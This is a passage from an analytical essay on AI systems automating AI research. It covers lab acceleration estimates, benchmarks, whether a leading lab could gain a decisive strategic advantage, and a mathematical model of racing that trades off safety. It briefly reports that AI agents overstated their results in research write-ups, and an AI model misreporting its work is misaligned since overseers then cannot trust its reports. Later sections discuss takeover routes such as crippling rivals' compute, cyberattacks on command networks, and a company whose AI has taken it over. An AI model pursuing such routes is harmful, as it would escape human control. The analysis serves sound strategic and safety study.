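Claude's 26% share of the work is hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude finished that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be much larger, because Claude does help with most of the rest, or smaller, if supervising Claude takes nearly as long as doing the work. Claude's share of the work may also overstate its contribution to improving the next model, because the tasks that people still lead may include most of the important decisions.

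Benjamin Todd has extrapolated the rise from 1% to 26% in five months. His projection has Claude leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and close to fully automating it by the end of that year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Growth could easily slow, since companies hand over the easiest work first. It could also speed up for a while if one new ability, such as working reliably for several days, lets models take over many more tasks.

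### What OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta report

OpenAI based its September 2026 announcement of a "research intern" on its own measurements of how its researchers work. The researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than other OpenAI teams' use. They now write code faster and run more experiments, and the agents take on harder tasks and succeed at them more often.

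OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. It also says that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Trade coverage was bolder, as in Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The system that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would still have human supervisors, so OpenAI could reach that goal without achieving full recursive self-improvement.

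Google DeepMind is the main exception to the reported acceleration. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The lab's internal index of model ability kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more compute and investment in the organisation.

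In 2024 AI was generating just over a quarter of Google's new code, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The share has since grown to more than half, but the pace at which Google's models improve has not visibly changed. This is the best available evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without greatly speeding up its AI progress.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, the broader of the two senses. His remark gives a different impression from the October finding, but the two can be consistent. Improvements get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI's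 help, and a steady trend could hide a large contribution from AI. Things may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely when he explained the lab's faster releases.

Microsoft and Meta have disclosed much less, so outsiders have no good way to tell how much of their research AI does. Microsoft said in 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of its code, according to Transformer, and its public statements since then have mostly been about the limits it wants to place on autonomous systems. Zuckerberg claimed in July 2025 that Meta's AI had begun to improve itself, but he gave no figures.

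### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. In November 2026 METR, an outside group, published a much closer look at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

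METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

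The estimate depends on how the scores are analysed and which models are included. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do. Mowshowitz points out that someone who leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

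METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

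Readers cannot check the most important parts of this because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The redactions include the reasons for giving AI most of the credit and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, so Anthropic could not simply dictate the result. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to weigh it together.

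Others who follow the subject closely had expected less. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying for months that their private information was alarming.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If models improve twice as fast, researchers must have sped up by much more than that, explains Cotra, who works for METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version. Models get better through more training compute and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and only software progress has sped up, software must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double.

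Researchers are also only part of what produces better software, because they need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour has increased, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. The same arithmetic applied to the whole of METR's range gives very different answers:

| Speed of model progress, compared with before | Speed of software progress | Effective research labour |
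|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The figure must be even higher by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, no matter how many.

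The tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold gain reported by the staff, but that agreement deserves only a little weight because staff reports are unreliable and Cotra's calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The low end of METR's range would fit Kwa's estimate from the spring just as well. Still, a threefold increase in the pace of software progress would be evidence against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments had also been growing unusually fast. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double that pace.

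Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

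Both sides have a reasonable position, because the best estimate is 1.9 and the threshold is 2. The disagreement illustrates how hard it is to tie rules to a quantity that nobody can measure to within 30%.

### Research problems set by outsiders

Outsiders have also tested models on research directly. In 2025 the standard test was METR's RE-Bench, a set of self-contained research problems on which models beat people for the first two hours and then fell behind. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer at the time that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks alone, but that is no longer true.

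METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

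In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can come up with good new ideas, which is different from doing long tasks. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

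The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a published method is a success selected from many researchers' ideas, most of which failed. An average researcher with the same budget might not have done much better than 15%. But an AI meant to drive progress by itself must sometimes find what the best researchers find. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A company that cannot trust its agents' reports has to check them, and checking already takes up much of its employees' time.

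Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions on which the original authors had not yet published, so the models could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected the research on both questions. Two questions are a very small sample, and the models are now several months old, but the combination of competent engineering and unconvincing research matches what Anthropic's staff said in the spring.

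*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reports contrary evidence. It tests how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designs each experiment and draws the conclusions, but the same coding agent runs every experiment, so better programming gives a model no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by the 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models would have matched the best experts around mid-2026.

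This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is acquiring research taste, and it is directly relevant to the compute bottleneck. However, someone else had supplied the questions, and choosing an efficient way to answer a question is a narrower skill than deciding which question would lead to a better model. Recruited experts may also do worse on an unfamiliar task than on problems they have studied for years.

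### Why the measurements disagree

People disagree partly because they count different things. In the same month, one company could produce eight times as much code, see a fourfold gain per researcher and improve its model less than twice as fast. Comparing Google's steady index with Anthropic's lines of code is a mistake. Comparing it with METR's estimate for Anthropic is fairer, and on that comparison the two companies do seem to differ.

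Anthropic's and Google's figures might differ because Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and uses them more heavily, while Google was behind on coding for much of 2026. Each company also has its own index, with different tests. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than the others, or that Anthropic's index overstates the speed-up.

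AI does best where a computer can score the result, which explains why Claude can speed up a training program 52-fold and still trail people on judgement. This may also distort the measures of overall progress. Agents that do research will mostly improve whatever has a score, and the indices consist of scored tasks, so models could improve quickly on AECI but more slowly at work that is harder to grade. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and it remains unclear how well the finding applies to messier work.

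Companies also have reasons to prefer certain answers. Anthropic has told investors that it plans to automate its research, and Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on the claim that progress has sped up. High figures help with both. Google may benefit from a finding of no acceleration when regulators are paying attention, but talk of self-improvement helps it promote a new Gemini. These incentives don't mean that the figures are false, but companies decide what to measure and when to publish, and Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders depend almost entirely on such patchy, voluntary releases.

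### What an accelerating loop would look like

METR's estimate compares two periods. It shows that Anthropic sped up, but not whether the loop is self-reinforcing, in which case the pace would increase again with each of the next two generations of models. Cotra notes that extrapolating the recent acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, but that extrapolation is based on only one observed change of pace.

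AI's contribution could still be growing even if research held steady at the doubled pace, because faster research exhausts the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to maintain that pace. The sign to look for is therefore a pace that keeps rising while compute grows no faster than usual. Three or four successive generations of models would be enough to see it, which might take about a year at the current rate of releases.

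Tracking the pace of progress also requires a measure that is hard to distort. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and published his company's history of it. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time at both companies. It is useful because it predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining and does not depend on the later training that teaches models to solve problems like those in tests. It therefore misses all the progress made in that later training, which includes much of what makes a good coding agent. Someone watching for acceleration would need both loss and an index like AECI.

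Neither one shows whether AI is the cause. To find out, companies could record how their researchers spend their time and which tasks AI has taken over, all using the same list of tasks. Epoch AI has proposed such a list, modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. A shared list would make a figure like Anthropic's 26% comparable with one from OpenAI or Google.

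An experiment would be more convincing. A company could give some of its research teams last year's model for a few months, let the others use the newest one, and compare how much each group improved the software with the same compute. The loop would be accelerating if each new model gave a bigger boost than the last, and the increase outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Competing companies will be reluctant to slow their own researchers, though, and METR's experience with developers suggests that the researchers would object too.

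## Whether the first company would keep a growing lead

The first company to make AI research speed itself up would keep its advantage only if the others could not catch up. Sotala (2016) notes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean being able to achieve "complete world domination".

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's reasoning. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead matters little if AI improves slowly, because the runner-up soon reaches the same level. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence within weeks, the first project could complete that transition before the second has properly started it. Even if the second project had already started, it might be far less capable when the first finished.

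Anthropic made a commercial version of this argument to investors in 2023. It wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, partly to build a model called "Claude-next", which would cost a billion dollars and be ten times as powerful as any existing AI, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). Anthropic also predicted that competitors would be unable to catch up with whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026, a period that is now almost over.

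### Who has led since 2025

The record score for an AI model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index passed from one company to another five times between January 2025 and June 2026.

| Model that took the record | Company | Date | Time until another company took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 31, 2025 | 16 days |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 days |
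| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | At least 12 weeks |

OpenAI held the record on all but 39 days between the start of 2025 and June 9, 2026, but its lead did not steadily grow. The record rises by about 14 points a year, or one point about every 26 days. In February 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 1.6 points of each other, or about six weeks of progress. In late May OpenAI was four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's newest model on general sale, which is more than three months of progress. That lead disappeared twelve days later when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

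The index is also less precise than the ranking suggests. Fable 5 beat OpenAI's best model by less than one point, and its score could be three points too high or too low. People in the industry did not always agree with the index either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, although OpenAI held the record on the index for most of that time. It describes the two companies as now too close to call.

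Which company leads also depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in the autumn, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, which matters more for automating AI research. The newest models show the same pattern. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable work but thought it was bad at software engineering.

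Google's recovery is some evidence against the idea that self-improvement decides the race. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23 Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Google attributed this to compute and investment, not to the kind of speed-up from AI that METR found at Anthropic. This is only one model, but it suggests that money and chips can still make up for less automated research.

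Meta is further back. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155 in August 2026, a level OpenAI had passed six months earlier. But Meta has gained ground since its expensive hiring began. Its best model trailed the leader by 12 points in April 2025 and by 7 in August 2026. The only Microsoft models on the list are the small Phi models, the last from December 2024. The list ends before MAI-Base-2, so the main evidence of where Microsoft stands is what Mustafa Suleyman told his staff.

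The 2023 forecast concerns the models that come after 2026, so it could still come true. But if the leaders were becoming impossible to catch, they should have started to pull ahead by now. Instead, two companies founded in 2023 have come close to them. Elon Musk's xAI was within a point of the record in July 2025, though it has since slipped back, and the Chinese company Moonshot now makes the best open-weight model. The forecast looks more accurate for companies with little compute. The French company Mistral released its highest-scoring model so far in April 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI had reached the same score.

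### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models show how soon an ability becomes available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a proprietary model on public sale matched each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from a US company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

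The lag of open-weight models grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so these launches show no clear trend.

Most other measurements give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

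| What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
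| Eight tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows suggest that open-weight models do best on tests their developers could prepare for, so their lag is probably longer than three months. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to struggle as the leading companies move into specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, which has hardly any good tests yet. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

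Anyone with enough chips can run Kimi, so Meta or Microsoft could build on it if their own research failed. Even if Kimi is ten months behind the leading models, this limits how far behind a company can fall.

### Three months behind can be a small gap or a huge one

These lags are time leads, meaning the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's present level. A time lead can change quite differently from a capability lead, which is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment.

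Suppose two companies follow the same path, with the rival always three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, three months is half a doubling, and the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's (2^0.5). If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, three months contains three doublings, and the leader's AI is 8 times as capable (2^3).

| Time for capability to double | Capability lead of a company three months ahead |
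|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

The leader is no further ahead in time, because the rival still reaches every milestone three months later. In a real example from Mozilla's figures, open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If that length doubled every month, the same lag would mean closed models could handle tasks 21 times as long.

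The small gaps between companies in 2025 and 2026 are only moderately reassuring. Davidson and Houlden think an automated company might make three years' progress in four months. A rival three months behind it would then lack more than two years of progress at today's pace.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a company might get a decisive lead even if AI took years to transform the world. His reasoning, which he restated in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, was that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its neighbours' could probably have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Leads of that size are common, and in 2019 he thought a company could probably keep one.

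According to the review, the argument was flawed because Kokotajlo had measured the lead in ideas in one part and in time in another. He compares the companies to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

The time lead can even shrink. If the leader knows 30 useful methods that its rival does not, and the rival learns ten new ones a month, the leader is three months ahead. If AI lets the rival learn 100 a month, the same 30 methods give the leader only nine days, and it would need 300 to stay three months ahead. Whether it can find that many depends on where its ideas come from. If 90% of them are public, most of the ideas that help the leader also help its rival.

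Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would have enough of a lead. AI researchers could help a company reach that share, since they work in-house and publish only if the company wants them to. The share of progress that a company makes in secret may therefore be a better guide to its future lead than its position on an index.

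### What could lengthen a time lead

A company can keep its best model for its own researchers. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026, and at the end of May Fortune (2026) reported that only selected outsiders had access. Anthropic limited access because Mythos can find flaws in software and combine them into sophisticated attacks, and it wanted those outsiders to repair their own software first. For at least two months, Anthropic's researchers had a better coding model than the public could buy. This helps to explain how Anthropic made up a three-month gap on the index in twelve days.

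A company that keeps a model back gives up a lot of revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. That money pays for chips, so selling AI can lengthen a lead as well as shorten it. Grace doubts that companies will find it hard to choose between selling AI and hoarding it, because one option will probably be obviously better at the time. She argues that a lone inventor of writing should not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power, even though writing must have looked like a good way to speed up further invention.

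A company can also do some of both, by selling each model once it has finished the next. The delay becomes less of a commercial disadvantage as progress accelerates. Customers would be buying year-old technology if generations were a year apart, but they may hardly notice a delay of two months.

A company known as the leader has other advantages. It can attract staff and investors more easily, get data from its users, and lobby for regulations that make it harder for newcomers to compete. Kokotajlo lists these advantages but has not measured them.

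More chips can make up for worse software. A leader with 100,000 chips and software good enough to run ten AI researchers on each would have a million AI researchers. A rival with 200,000 chips and software half as efficient would run five on each, and also have a million. The rival's next improvements should be easier to find, because the leader has already made them. In the simplest version of the growth formula, with λ and r both equal to 1, the rival's software improves twice as fast as the leader's. If the leader's efficiency doubles every six months, the rival's doubles every three. After six months their software is equally efficient, and the rival, with twice the chips, can do twice as much research.

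A leader that also has the most chips is much harder to catch. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, though copying helps them considerably. Many Chinese companies were in roughly this position in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

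### The fast follower

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute and labour in AI research, has asked why self-improvement should favour the company that pays for it. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A competitor could buy access, use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

For the follower to overtake OpenAI, the example must also assume that it has some other advantage, such as more chips or better researchers, because OpenAI would have GPT-8 too and could start using it first. If the two companies were otherwise equal, OpenAI would finish GPT-9 first, by about as long as it had kept GPT-8 to itself. The follower might well be able to afford the extra chips or better researchers with the money it saved. Even without overtaking, it could charge less than a leader that has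 to recover its research costs.

The usual reply is that the leader would not sell GPT-8. It could use its best agents internally and sell a weaker general model, or several specialized models that can't help with AI research. It could also limit how much each customer uses. Running an automated laboratory might take millions of copies of a model, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary use. A contract might forbid customers from building competing AI, but nobody has shown how a company would enforce that against a rival that only used GPT-8 to write code.

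Holding back models works best for a leader with no close competitor. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar quality, each loses customers by holding back, and a follower needs only one of them to sell access. The argument for a lasting lead therefore depends partly on the leader already being well ahead.

### How knowledge leaks

A follower can also use distillation, which means training its model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion researchers have used to distill DeepSeek-R1. It estimates that distillation lets a company match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though it calls the evidence shoddy.

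Distillation copies some abilities better than others. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at each step, into a model with 1.5 billion. The smaller model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. A copied model may therefore look closer to the original than it is. It also has to learn some skills by trial and error, because a record of another model's work cannot fully replace practice. A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, as OpenAI does.

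Sometimes a company can match a rival's advance just because it has heard that the advance is possible. *model capabilities and four minute mile* compares this to running, where several people ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one 130 days later. Academics with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Competing companies also read the same research and try many of the same ideas, so some would make a discovery independently even if the leader kept it secret.

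Published research and departing staff help leaders as well as followers. A rich company can read a poor one's papers, take apart its open-weight models and hire its researchers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI or Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The movement of people and ideas probably keeps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google close together, since they have similar resources, but does less to help companies with a tenth of the compute keep up.

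Theft could be the fastest way for the leader's advances to reach others. Using a published idea requires training a new model, which takes about three months, whereas a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it immediately, given enough chips. The thief would have to steal again when the leader's next model came out.

It is not clear whether leaks will keep up with faster research. Kokotajlo points out that spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from an entire economy, while an AI company might have to protect its secrets for only a few months. Employees would also take as long to change jobs as they do now, however fast research became. And a leader whose agents do most of the research could let fewer people see its secrets, which would close the most important source of leaks so far. But a rival's automated laboratory could learn from a small hint much faster than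 people can.

### What a lead must achieve outside the laboratory

A lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough for the company to use it. If it takes three years to build enough factories to dominate an industry, a company three months ahead will face competitors with equally good AI long before it has finished. A short lead would be decisive only if the company could do something irreversible within a few weeks, such as crippling its rivals' computers.

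High test scores do not guarantee useful work either. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when Hong gave them real tasks from its work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a dissenting view for Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves, and that a small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world combined. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Today's leading companies are much bigger, and by the same arithmetic, one with $80 billion a year to spend would need to become 125 times as productive,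 which is still a very large increase.

Selling AI also spreads the power it brings. Grace notes that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving their maker control of anything, because customers would direct them.

A company would also have to deal with governments, and Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to take over the world by force. Better AI would not easily change the military balance, because nuclear powers can retaliate. Luisa Rodriguez reports the view of two podcast guests that an attacker would need to be almost certain a first strike would work, which is difficult because nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Even a 95% chance of success would be an enormous gamble. The guests think the most plausible route is a cyberattack on the networks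 that connect leaders to their weapons, since some command bunkers are 700 metres underground.

Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the US government not by war but through lobbying and activism made much more effective by AI, and he usually assumes that the company's own AI has already taken over the company. Elections and legislation take time, though, and the company would have to hide both its lead and its intentions in the meantime. Bostrom expected that large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming would want to monitor or take control of the leading projects.

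## How belief in a winning lead affects speed and caution

Belief in a decisive lead can start a race even if no such lead is possible. If two companies each think that the first to build self-improving AI will dominate the other, both have a reason to work faster and skip precautions, and each will take the other's hurry as confirmation of that belief.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

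Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by keeping its own safety below s − Δ. It has two options:

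- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up can expect s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ. It then succeeds with about that probability, so it can expect about s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader therefore has to reduce its safety to:

s = Δ / e

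With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried to keep a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would get a payoff of 0.3 by losing and 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

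| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Enmity measures how much worse a team expects second place to be than first, so believing in a decisive lead raises it even between teams that don't dislike each other. If second place is really only slightly worse, with a true enmity of 0.1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead could be completely safe. But if both teams wrongly believe that the winner will control everything, they act as if enmity were 1, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%.

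In their model, Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. If the runner-up's enmity is 1, it drops its precautions altogether, and a leader that kept its safety above 0.2 would lose to it. So a company that dismisses the idea of a decisive lead may still cut corners because a competitor takes it seriously. Fear of Google had a similar effect on OpenAI's founders in 2015.

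### More rivals and more information

The model also covers larger races in which teams know less about each other. Each team's capability is then a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. With a maximum of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
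|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

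More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position might already be winning, and every precaution it drops puts that win at risk. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that being careful could let the rival overtake it. AI companies are closer to this second case, since they publish test scores and the best models are often only weeks apart.

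Secrecy is not an easy remedy, though, because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, rivals that know nothing about each other will find it hard to trust each other. It would help if outside inspectors could confirm that a company was taking its precautions without revealing how good its next model was.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the race is a single event with one winner, and a disaster is total and equally bad for everyone, so its percentages are not forecasts. Real companies release a new AI model every few months and can learn from small failures. They also don't know their own safety level, whereas the teams in the model choose theirs exactly.

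The results depend heavily on how much each precaution slows a team. If it slowed the team by half as much, the same derivation would give a safety level of 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Precautions that customers or regulators demand might not set a company back overall, which is roughly what Amodei is counting on in his "race to the top".

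The teams also have no way to call off the race, an option that later work has added. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a dangerous race.

### Spending a lead, or giving it away

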